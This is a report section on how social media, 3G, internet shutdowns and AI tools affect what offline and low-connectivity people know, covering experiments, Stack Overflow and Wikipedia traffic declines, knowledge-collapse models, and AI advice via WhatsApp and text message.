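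A larger follow-up took place before the 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that participants either avoided multimedia on WhatsApp or limited their use to ten minutes a day (five, according to the slides) for four weeks. They saw less misinformation but also kept up less with political news. Ventura and Tucker, whose final sample had 2,220 people, found no change in participants' judgments of what was true.

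These experiments found different effects on three things that "being well informed" might mean. Knowledge of real events falls a little when people leave Facebook. Exposure to falsehoods falls more, at least on WhatsApp, although researchers rely on what participants remember seeing, and people who have promised to avoid videos may under-report them. The accuracy of people's beliefs hardly changes. People who lose one of these services seem to end up with less information, both true and false, and about the same ability to tell which is which.

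What people receive through a service matters as much as whether they have it. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany to follow two extra accounts for two weeks. Some followed news organizations, and the others followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. The news group learned more about current affairs and judged claims more accurately, so adding reliable news improved accuracy even though removing a mixture of news and rumor had barely changed it.

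### When 3G arrived

3G was the first mobile network on which people could freely browse the web and watch videos, so its spread gives evidence about people who had little or no internet before. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined maps of 3G's expansion with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. It compared changes in opinion between regions that got 3G earlier and regions that got it later.

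Over the decade, 3G coverage reached another 39 percent of the population in the average region. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this lowered the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from an average of 77 percent. The effects were stronger among rural people and those with less income or education, the groups most likely to be offline now.

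People can lose confidence in a government without learning the truth about it, but Guriev and colleagues give several reasons to think that opinion reflected the facts. Real corruption incidents, including those exposed in the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, changed perceptions more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. This is what should happen if people compare what they learn with what they had assumed. For example, learning that one in ten ministers takes bribes will improve someone's opinion of the government if they had assumed that half do, and worsen it if they had assumed that none do.

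Where the government censored the internet, 3G still brought more people online, but approval did not fall. Where the internet was free, approval fell more if the government controlled newspapers and broadcasters, presumably because people had few other sources of independent news. The first result supports the view that disclosure matters more than connection, since a connection without independent information changed little. The second supports those who stress access, because people with an uncensored connection could learn things that officials would not tell them.

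Richer or faster-changing regions may have got 3G first, and those differences could explain the fall in approval. Guriev and colleagues therefore also compared regions by how often lightning strikes, because lightning damages masts and slows the building of networks, especially in poorer countries. Approval fell less where frequent lightning had delayed 3G. They also found that 2G networks, which barely allow browsing, did not lower approval, and that 3G did not affect confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves. Iraqis who lived near air strikes likewise relied on what they could observe.

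The lightning estimates suggest that the news also reached people without smartphones. Guriev and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate, roughly the share of people who change their minds after receiving a message, among those who could have been persuaded. For countries in the poorer half of the sample, it came to

115 percent / N

where N is the average number of people who hear the message for each connected smartphone. If only the owner heard it, N would be 1 and the rate would be 115 percent, which is impossible. If each phone reached ten people, it would be about 12 percent, which is believable. Either what people read on their phones traveled well beyond the owners, or the lightning method overstates the effect of 3G. Both could be true.

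The study doesn't show that people's beliefs became more accurate overall. It had no data to test how much false news contributed to the loss of confidence in government, but it describes how Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 presidential campaign in Brazil spread false stories through WhatsApp. In Europe, 3G helped populist parties but no other opposition parties, which is hard to explain if people were only learning about their governments' failings.

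### Shutdowns and blackouts

An internet shutdown removes far more than one app, and it affects everyone in an area. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Iranian authorities cut most of the country off from the global internet. The Associated Press reported at the time that Israel's military was using its Persian-language channels online to announce upcoming strikes, but people inside Iran could no longer see the announcements.

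The Iranian authorities imposed another near-total shutdown in January 2026 during mass protests, this time disrupting phone calls as well. During the shutdown, people had little way of learning what was happening in other cities. The government later put the number of dead at about 3,100, while HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, counted more than twice as many. The death toll remained disputed even after the network was restored, because the state held the most complete records.

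Afghanistan's Taliban government began cutting fiber-optic internet in several provinces in September 2025, and a provincial spokesman said the aim was to prevent immorality. On September 29 the whole country lost the internet and most phone service for about two days. Taliban officials then denied that they had banned the internet and blamed worn-out cables, according to the Associated Press. Afghans therefore had two official explanations of the shutdown and, for two days, almost no way to compare them.

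These reports show what people could not find out, but contain little about what they came to believe instead. Measuring that would require a survey that asks questions with known answers, and surveys are hardest to run when phones are down and a wrong answer might be dangerous. Comparing beliefs before and after a shutdown would not be enough to isolate its effect, because authorities usually cut the network because of a protest, a war or an election, and any of these would produce rumors on its own. A better comparison would be between neighboring districts that faced the same events but lost the network at different times.

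Researchers have had more success recording behavior. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour examined the shutdown that Egypt's government imposed during the uprising of January 2011. Protests in Cairo spread to more places afterward. Hassanpour argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves and talked face to face with people nearby. But the shutdown came on a Friday that protesters had already chosen for large marches, so the protests might have spread anyway.

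Natural disasters can cut communications. Cabello's *Rumors during a natural disaster may facilitate greater evacuation* summarizes a study of towns that suffered little damage in a disaster. More residents moved to evacuation shelters in towns where trust in government was low and where people had strong ties with neighbors of a different religion, class or age. These ties seemed to help rumors spread during blackouts, and the rumors encouraged people to leave.

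Social ties usually help people in a disaster, but here they may have led to evacuations that turned out to be unnecessary. Walking to a shelter because of a doubtful rumor can still be reasonable. The towns in the study may also have differed in other ways, and a blackout cuts off televisions as well as phones, so a battery radio is one of the few remaining sources for people who own one. The link with distrust fits what Bordia and DiFonzo found at the manufacturing company.

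### How fewer links can protect a correct view

Of this evidence, only the small and uncertain drop in false beliefs among Americans who left Facebook favors the idea that distance from shared sources protects people. The best theoretical argument for the idea comes from models of groups that learn by trying things. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal set out the basic model in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

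In these models, each member of a group repeatedly picks whichever of two options, such as two treatments for an illness, currently seems better. Everyone sees their own results and those of the people they are linked to, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Only people who use a treatment produce evidence about it, so if early results make a good treatment look bad, everyone may abandon it and never discover the mistake.

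Suppose three healers, Amina, Bashir and Carla, know that an old treatment cures 50 percent of patients. A new one cures 60 percent, but they know only that it cures either 60 or 40 percent. All three start out thinking 60 percent is twice as likely as 40 percent, so each tries the new treatment on five patients.

A cure is 1.5 times as likely with the good version as with the bad one (0.6/0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as likely with the bad version. The odds that the new treatment is the good version are therefore

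2 × 1.5^(cures − failures)

counting every result that a healer knows about. When the odds drop below 1, the healer goes back to the old treatment.

The new treatment now does badly by chance. Amina cures one patient of five, Bashir two of five and Carla three of five, for six cures and nine failures in total. The table shows how likely each healer then thinks it is that the new treatment is better. In one case all three share their results, and in the other Amina and Carla each talk only to Bashir, who lives between them.

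| Healer | Cures out of five | Everyone shares results | Amina and Carla talk only to Bashir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 37% | 28% |
| Bashir | 2 | 37% | 37% |
| Carla | 3 | 37% | 67% |

If everyone shares results, all three go back to the old treatment and never learn that the new one is better. If Carla doesn't hear about Amina's patients, she knows of five cures and five failures, which leaves her opinion where it started, so she keeps using the new treatment. Suppose that from then on it cures exactly three in five patients. Bashir, who sees Carla's results, returns to it after two more rounds of them. Amina returns to it after three rounds of Bashir's results. All three then use the better treatment, because Carla didn't hear about Amina's patients.

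Across all possible first-round results, the probability that everyone gives up the new treatment after that round is 9.5 percent when all three share results and 5.7 percent when Amina and Carla talk only to Bashir. The drawback is delay, since in this example Amina gives her patients the worse treatment for five rounds. Zollman found the same trade-off in computer simulations, where groups with fewer links settled on the better option more often but took longer to settle.

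Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) describes how a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The study was wrong, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did not revive the idea until the 1980s. If fewer researchers had known of the 1954 result, some might have kept looking.

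Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They reran the simulations with a much wider range of assumptions and found that having fewer links helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the group was small, the two options were nearly equal, and each round produced little evidence. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as likely as sparsely connected ones to find the better option, and they found it sooner.

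For example, if each of the three healers treated 50 patients in the first round instead of five, the chance that they would all wrongly give up the new treatment would be about 0.5 percent, even if they shared everything. Fewer links could then improve their chances by at most half a percentage point, and would still slow them down. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2020), Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed other assumptions in Zollman's model, including how scientists decide when to abandon a theory, and concluded that the effect of connection depends heavily on the circumstances.

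Some decisions in poor villages fall within the narrow range. A farmer choosing between two seed varieties with similar yields gets one result a year, which also depends on the weather, and compares it with a handful of neighbors' results. If they all followed the same AI system instead, one bad season might make them all drop a good variety, much as the five villages testing a seed could all be wrong together. But Carla could correct the others only because she was still in touch with Bashir. If Amina had been completely isolated, she would have given up the new treatment for good after curing one patient in five.

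The model does not apply to facts such as the date of a vaccination session, which nobody learns by experiment and which hearing from fewer people does not make easier to find out. The model also assumes that everybody reports honestly. If looters or smugglers supply some of the reports, a person with few contacts is less likely to hear from somebody who contradicts them.

### From people who quit to people who never had it

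The experiments provide only limited evidence about the 2 billion people who are offline. Participants were unusual even among social media users. Meta, the owner of Facebook, showed invitations to 10.6 million people to get the 19,857 in the American sample. All participants had accounts and were willing to stop using them for the sum offered. They also kept search engines, news sites and messaging apps, including WhatsApp. Someone who loses one source among dozens should be less affected than someone who has only a radio and a few neighbors.

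The experiments were also short. A person who leaves Facebook for five weeks still has years of schooling, reading and earlier news to judge a headline by. If being offline makes people less informed mainly by depriving them of this background, an experiment lasting a few weeks would not detect it. The small effects on knowledge may therefore underestimate the effect of lifelong lack of access, at least for political news.

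Accuracy of belief is harder to extrapolate to people who have never been online. People who have never used WhatsApp have not seen years of forwarded videos, so they may hold fewer of the false beliefs that spread there, but they may also have had less practice at spotting false claims. The difference between heavy and light users in Brazil suggests that the same change can affect people in opposite ways depending on what they were receiving before, and it is hard to apply to offline villagers because they resemble neither group.

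A participant who quits also lives among people who haven't, and still hears news from friends, much as someone without internet access hears from a shopkeeper what is in a messaging group. In this respect the experiments resemble ordinary life offline more than they resemble a shutdown, in which the friends lose access too. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing a platform for everyone could also change what news organizations choose to cover, which an experiment on individuals can't measure.

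The 3G study is a better guide to people who have never been online because it records what happened when a network reached places that had none. It includes many poor and rural people, covers a decade, and counts everyone in a region whether or not they bought a phone. But it measures opinions of governments. Neither it nor the experiments offer evidence on practical facts such as a dose, a price or a planting date, which are the facts offline people most often need.

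Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) are running a much broader experiment, described in *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*. They planned to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut down on social media for two weeks, with data collection continuing through 2026. News knowledge is one of the four main outcomes, and the team will examine whether the effects differ between rich and poor countries. As in earlier experiments, though, they can recruit only people who already use social media. To learn what the internet does for everyone else, researchers would need to connect some randomly chosen villages before others and test what people in both know about prices, illnesses and clinic hours.

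## Does AI weaken the sources that offline people depend on?

AI could leave people in a village worse informed even if none of them uses it. Much of what a nurse, shopkeeper or radio presenter tells them began as something a stranger wrote in public. For example, an agronomist might answer a question about blotchy cassava leaves on a public website, and an agricultural adviser with a smartphone might find the answer and explain it to a farmer who has no connection.

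AI could change every step. The person with the question might ask a chatbot in private, so the agronomist never writes the answer. The adviser might get a chatbot answer that is clearer than the agronomist's, or one that applies to a different country. The office where the farmer meets the adviser might close because most clients now get advice online. Researchers have measured the decline in public questions and website visits fairly well. The evidence on intermediaries who use AI is patchier, and the best studies of office closures predate chatbots. The claim that AI has already made offline people worse informed is therefore an inference from evidence about separate steps.

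### Fewer questions in public

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, provided the first clear evidence of a decline. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), an early version of a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, studied the site after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16 percent relative to these sites. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the published version put the fall at about a quarter within six months. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 26 percent fewer questions with an accepted answer, meaning one the asker had marked as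 helpful.

Easy questions have largely disappeared since then. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. Among questions about the programming language Python, the share that were basic fell from a third before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years after its release, while the share that were advanced rose from 15 to 54 percent. Because the total number of questions shrank, the number of advanced questions may have fallen as well. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in subjects that people had already asked about many times, where chatbots had the most material to learn from.

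Losing easy questions does little harm if good answers to them are already online. Questions about a minor crop or a local illness probably resemble the rarer Stack Overflow subjects that gained share. But few people have written about these topics in public, so each missing answer matters more. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats and company wikis. In that case the knowledge still exists, but an adviser searching the web can't find it.

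### Fewer visits to Wikipedia and news sites

Human traffic to all language editions of Wikipedia fell by 8 percent in 2025 and by an average of 11.7 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a white paper that Wikimedia's Swiss chapter commissioned. In May 2026 people viewed 12.4 billion pages, the lowest monthly figure since the count began in 2015.

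AI search summaries explain part of the decline. Google introduced AI Overviews, generated answers above the search results, to all American users in May 2024 but not to most Europeans until later. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. Search visits to the English versions fell by about 5 percent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. That is small beside the total loss of readers, but the data end in 2024. Overviews have since spread from 15 percent of American searches in mid-2025 to 43 percent by mid-2026, according to figures in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026).

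So far, editing on Wikipedia has held up better than readership. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reports that monthly registrations of new editors fell by 36 percent between 2016 and 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37 percent. Henner thinks the encyclopedia has never been better but fears that too few people will replace its experienced editors, because editors, like donors, start out as readers. Registrations were falling long before ChatGPT, and Henner says AI accelerated a decline that began with younger people's habits. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that engagement on English Wikipedia dropped immediately when ChatGPT came out. On the pages where editors coordinate their work, it found no lasting change in trend beyond what changes in article editing would predict.

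If AI weakened Wikipedia, many offline people would lose little in their own language. Swahili Wikipedia has about 80,000 articles for 100 million speakers, by Henner's count. A Tanzanian nurse who looks something up probably relies on the English edition, and so do many of the people who make offline copies of Wikipedia for schools.

News sites have lost search visitors much faster. Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment with more than 1,000 people who installed a browser extension in early 2026. The extension removed AI Overviews from Google for a random selection of them. When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 40 percent. People who saw overviews did not rate their searches any better. The overviews list their sources, but *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a source in only about 1 percent of visits.

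Publishers' page views from Google Search fell by 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat reported in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Their total weekly page views fell by only 6 percent in 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year with fewer elections. Chatbots supplied less than 1 percent of referrals, too few to make up for the lost search traffic.

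Search traffic fell most at small publishers, by 60 percent over two years compared with 22 percent at large ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Search Referral Traffic Down 60% For Small Publishers, Data Shows*. A rural radio presenter who reads out the district news is more likely to get it from a small publisher than from a global newspaper. However, the figures cover only Chartbeat's clients, which may not include most of the newspapers that such presenters use.

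It is harder to show that lost traffic has reduced reporting. Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But two of those three years came before AI Overviews, so AI can explain only part of the fall.

Few websites have responded by withdrawing their material from AI answers. Since August 31, 2026, any site has been able to leave AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search results. A week later, more than 99.5 percent of nearly 15,000 sites that block other AI crawlers were still appearing as sources, and Liu found no sign of departures by mid-November. Most site owners apparently prefer a few clicks to none, since a competitor would take their place in the overview. An adviser who reads only the overview will therefore keep getting material from these sites for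 as long as their owners can afford to produce it.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

If people stop working things out in public, the knowledge that everyone draws on could eventually shrink. Peterson (2024) argued that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge, and *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a formal model of how this could happen.

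In this model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how cassava diseases spread, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as what is wrong with one farmer's field. People who investigate their own case also add a little to general knowledge, much as a programmer who fixes a bug may post the solution. They investigate for their own benefit and ignore the benefit to others. AI gives them advice on their case without that work, so they investigate less and add less to general knowledge.

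That stock also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. In the model it changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + d

where X is the present stock, E is what people add to it, d is how much the world changes, and X′ is the stock in the next period. The stock is measured as precision, so a higher number means less uncertainty.

Suppose d is 0.25, the stock is 2 and people add 2 each period. Then 1/(2 + 2) + 0.25 = 1/2, so the stock stays at 2. If AI leads people to add only 1 each period, the stock falls to 1.71, then to 1.62, and eventually settles at 1.56, so halving what people add reduces general knowledge by about a fifth.

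In the simplest version of the model, people succeed if their general and specific knowledge are both close enough to the truth. If everyone's specific knowledge starts with a precision of 1, their chance of success is 58 percent. After AI arrives and the stock of general knowledge falls to 1.56, an AI user whose specific knowledge has improved to 2 succeeds 66 percent of the time. A person without AI, whose specific knowledge is still 1, succeeds 54 percent of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone has AI, so this offline person is an addition to their model. The example shows how AI could help its users while leaving people who never use it worse off than before.

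The loss of general knowledge could also cause further loss. Investigating one's own case is more worthwhile with some general knowledge, since a farmer who knows nothing about cassava diseases learns little by inspecting the leaves. When less general knowledge is available, people therefore put less effort into investigating, which reduces it further. Whether it eventually collapses depends on how sharply they reduce that effort.

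In the model, whether general knowledge survives depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If an already small stock of general knowledge shrinks to a quarter of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth and the reward for effort falls by half. If people then cut their effort to a quarter, they are still doing more than enough, and the stock recovers. If they cut it to a sixty-fourth, general knowledge gradually disappears. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, which means that a 1 percent drop in the reward reduces effort by about 4 percent. Below that threshold, more accurate AI erodes general knowledge but does not create a level too low to recover from. Above it, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses it all, and sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse inevitable.

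Such a strong reaction seems unlikely in most fields. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent lower reward would make people cut their effort by about a third. Medical students, for example, have to study anyway to get a license. Kallel and El Louadi note that the model's creators did not estimate the elasticity, and that people might spend the time they save on harder problems and publish the results. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, which would change its results on stability. In a village, older people can preserve knowledge for decades by teaching it to the young.

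The model's central assumption, that specific advice is useless without general knowledge, is often too strong. A farmer told to pull up certain plants can do so without understanding the disease. In the basic version, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge, although AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. When Acemoglu and colleagues changed the model to let AI generate knowledge, some knowledge survived even a collapse, but AI still reduced the stock of knowledge unless it could fully replace human learning.

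People can also resist the erosion by checking the answers AI gives them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model in which people either learn for themselves or copy an AI system. Copying takes little effort but brings the group no lasting gain unless people go back to learning for themselves when a copied answer fails. A farmer whose crop dies after bad advice will notice the failure, but has to get word back to the adviser before anyone else can learn from it.

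In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, better sharing of what people learn always helps, because each person's effort then benefits more people. The model divides the population into "islands" that share knowledge only among their own members. A village that was this isolated would lose nothing when people elsewhere stopped learning, but most offline people depend partly on outside knowledge, so they are exposed to some of the loss.

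### Intermediaries who use AI

An intermediary can also pass on AI's mistakes even when good information is still available. Jenia Yudytska, who researches how migrants use language technology, helps run Telegram groups for Ukrainian refugees in Austria, including two with about 3,700 and 8,300 members. Yudytska's *Digital mutual aid among migrants, in the shadow of ChatGPT* (Language on the Move, 2026) describes what happened when members began posting ChatGPT's answers.

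One Ukrainian read in a ChatGPT answer that the law required her to have health insurance, which is true in Germany but not in Austria. Another answer cited the City of Vienna's website for the claim that Ukrainians had to hand in their old refugee cards, but according to the site they did not have to. ChatGPT also cited a law on industrial chemicals as a law on the translation of documents.

Yudytska attributes the confusion with Germany to the larger amount of German material in the training data. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, points the same way. It found that systems trained on local or specialized data reliably improve what people learn, whereas replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject. The Telegram groups were already collecting local knowledge, though slowly and with errors of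 their own. Austrian offices give out much of their information orally, and group members often reported that different social workers had told them different things.

According to Yudytska, members held on to ChatGPT's claims more stubbornly than to ordinary rumors because the neat layout and legal citations looked official. Volunteers had to read the cited laws and websites to refute the claims, which made Yudytska want to quit. If enough volunteers quit, the groups would lose the people who catch mistakes. Other administrators welcomed the AI answers because they saved time. Members must now say when a post comes from AI, but someone who repeats the advice by phone to an offline relative could easily leave that out.

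This is one volunteer's experience, with no count of right and wrong answers. Yudytska acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes works very well, and uses machine translation to post official German announcements in Russian. This use is different because Yudytska can read the original and corrects the translation before posting it. Members then get accurate news sooner than they otherwise would.

The case for better-informed intermediaries is strongest in health care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on an assistant that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the assistant across 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic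 errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Patients did not need a phone to benefit, but their reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups.

Penda had fitted the assistant to its clinics and coached staff to use it, help that a nurse using an ordinary search engine doesn't get. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* cites a 2025 study in which AI Overviews appeared on 84 percent of searches about baby care and pregnancy, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. The good result in Nairobi and the failures in Thailand and Nigeria that the World Bank described suggest that an AI tool's results depend heavily on how well it fits the workplace.

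AI's likely effects on radio and teaching follow from how many people each presenter or teacher reaches. If AI raises the share of correct farming tips in a presenter's show from 80 to 90 percent, thousands of listeners hear half as many mistakes. But ten stations that use the same system may all broadcast the same mistake. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot could likewise spread a better explanation or an error to a whole class. These effects are inferred, and their size depends on how often presenters and teachers check what they pass on.

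### When offices close

Offline people also get information from institutions through service counters, printed notices and paper forms. These cost more per user as other people move online. Suppose an office costs $100,000 a year to run and serves 10,000 people, or $10 each. If 8,000 of them switch to a chatbot, the cost rises to $50 for each remaining visitor, and a government looking for savings has a stronger reason to close the office.

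Closing local offices can harm the people who rely on them. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, 2019) examined closures of US Social Security Administration offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. The number of people receiving these benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent and stayed lower. Applications fell by only 10 percent, so people who still applied were less likely to succeed. People with little education were among those most affected.

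Indiana went further and replaced much of its face-to-face welfare service. From 2007, IBM processed applications remotely in about two-thirds of the state's counties, and people there dealt with call centers and a website instead of their own caseworker. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer (2023) found in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that a year later enrollment had fallen by 15 percent for food assistance, 24 percent for cash assistance and 4 percent for Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The declines were larger in poorer counties.

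Both studies measured who received benefits, which is only indirect evidence of what people knew. They also covered everyone who used the services, including people with internet access. Indiana's system worked so badly that the state canceled the contract in 2009, and a well-run online service might do less damage. Neither case involved a chatbot, and the idea that chatbots will lead governments to close more offices is still a guess based on the costs.

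Chatbots could also improve in-person help. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys or a lack of information. If a chatbot answered simple questions from people who are online, staff would have more time for people who come in person, as long as the office stayed open.

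## Can AI answers reach people with little data or no smartphone?

Someone who lives far from an office might be able to ask a chatbot instead, if it worked on their phone and connection. For people who can afford only a little data, a written answer from an AI system can be far cheaper than a web page. Companies also offer AI by text message and phone call, which work on a basic phone, and developers are building models that need no network. Researchers have mostly studied chatbots on WhatsApp, so the best evidence is about people who already have some internet access.

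### Teachers in Sierra Leone

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 40,350 questions that 529 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to an AI chatbot over 17 months. The chatbot passed each question from WhatsApp to an OpenAI model and returned the answer. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), an early account of the project, explains that WhatsApp works better than a website on a poor network, and that teachers didn't need to download another app. In 2022, 83 percent of Sierra Leoneans had 3G coverage where they lived, but only 50 percent had the faster 4G.

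Each month, more teachers used the chatbot than web search for help with teaching. Teachers asked about 76 questions each on average, or four to five a month, although use fell over time. Some teachers shared phones, so the number of accounts may differ from the number of people who got answers.

The researchers compared the chatbot's answers with the top Google results for the same questions. Only 2 percent of the web pages came from Sierra Leone. Other teachers rated both without knowing which was which, and found the AI answers more relevant, more helpful and more often correct. Working teachers can judge relevance well, but their ratings are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a teacher who doesn't know the subject may believe a well-written mistake.

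AI was also much cheaper. An average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data and an AI answer 0.80. At $1.01 per gigabyte, the data for a thousand of each cost

web pages: 1,000 × 2,499 KB ≈ 2.38 GB, or $2.41

AI answers: 1,000 × 0.80 KB ≈ 0.0008 GB, or less than a tenth of a cent

Including computing costs raised the total for a thousand AI answers to $0.30, still about 87 percent less than the web pages. Computing has since become cheaper. The paper's December 2025 revision put the saving at 98 percent, which implies a cost of about five cents per thousand answers.

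In OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), a recorded conversation, Björkegren said that a thousand such answers would have cost about $30 before ChatGPT's release. Björkegren also said that AI was over 700 times more data-efficient than a web page, whereas the paper gives a ratio of 3,107. The lower ratio implies an answer of about 3.5 kilobytes, and the data for a thousand answers of that size would still cost less than half a cent.

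A teacher who would otherwise have opened three pages to find one fact would save more than these figures suggest, while one who would have found it in Google's list of results would save less. A web page may also contain a diagram or a related fact that a short answer leaves out.

Teachers pay only the data cost in the calculation, while whoever runs the chatbot pays for the computing and any fee for using WhatsApp. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* lists special rates for AI providers, which vary by country, and a price increase could make a free service too expensive to run. Few teachers could have paid for a subscription themselves. In 2023, ChatGPT's $20 monthly plan equaled 52 percent of monthly economic output per person in Sierra Leone.

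All the teachers in the study already had WhatsApp, so the study shows that AI can be a better use of scarce data, but not that it can reach people who have no data. The chatbot used an older model, and a current one would probably give better answers.

A smaller study found a similar result on ease of use. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (2026) tested a WhatsApp training chatbot against an online form with 47 primary school teachers in Cameroon. The teachers rated the chatbot higher for usability and overall experience, and about as easy to learn as the form. Because the comparison was with a form, the results are better evidence about WhatsApp than about AI.

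### Good advice and bad results in Kenya

People can like an AI system's answers and still be worse off for following them. Otis and colleagues tested this among Kenyan business owners in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The World Bank cites their trial as a case of AI helping only businesses that were already doing well. Columbia Business School reports that the 640 participants ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops, internet cafés and other businesses. A random half got an AI assistant on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4. The rest got business guides from the International Labour Organization, so the trial compared AI with written advice rather than with no advice.

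Over about two and a half months, the researchers asked owners about their revenue and profit and found no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of 2 or 3 percent, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

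Stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the stronger owners more often made changes that suited their business. One used the assistant to plan backup power for blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café. Weaker owners tended to make generic changes that sounded sensible but could add costs or reduce the profit on each sale.

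Lund and Teel expected people with less schooling to gain less from AI, but the weaker business owners ended up worse off. A survey like the one in Sierra Leone, which covered only whether the advice was relevant and helpful, might have missed this harm.

The result should apply most to open-ended questions, where an assistant offers several suggestions and the user has to choose among them. A mother who asks how much water to mix with a packet of rehydration salts needs one number and can use it without business sense, though the number may be wrong. AI advice may therefore be safer for people with little experience when the question is narrow and somebody has checked the answer.

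### AI by text message

Text messages can reach people who have no smartphone or data. In *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI*, a Center for Global Development post, Björkegren subtracts mobile broadband subscriptions from all mobile subscriptions to estimate that about 1.7 billion phones have no active internet service. Because many people have more than one subscription, Björkegren estimates that these phones belong to about a billion people.

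The technology is simple. A user texts a question to a short number, a computer passes it to an AI model, and the answer comes back as a text. The main obstacle is what operators charge organizations to send messages. Björkegren collected the lowest published prices and found a median of $5.33 per 100 messages, weighted by the number of phones without internet. The price was $0.08 in Ghana and $44.75 in Pakistan. *AI at the EU–AU Summit* estimates that the computing for 100 answers costs $0.09.

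The table compares the cost of a thousand answers by text message with the costs in Sierra Leone. In the text message rows, each answer is a single message of up to 160 characters from GPT-5.

| One thousand of each | Data or messages | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, Sierra Leone | $2.41 | none | $2.41 |
| AI answers on WhatsApp, Sierra Leone | less than $0.01 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
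| AI answers by text, Ghana | $0.80 | $0.90 | $1.70 |
| AI answers by text, median price | $53.30 | $0.90 | $54.20 |
| AI answers by text, Pakistan | $447.50 | $0.90 | $448.40 |

At the median price, messages make up 98 percent of the cost, so even a free AI model would barely make the service cheaper. The table also understates the difference, because text messages are short. The average answer on WhatsApp in Sierra Leone is 0.80 kilobytes, or about 800 characters, and would take five or six text messages. Users usually also have to pay for the texts they send.

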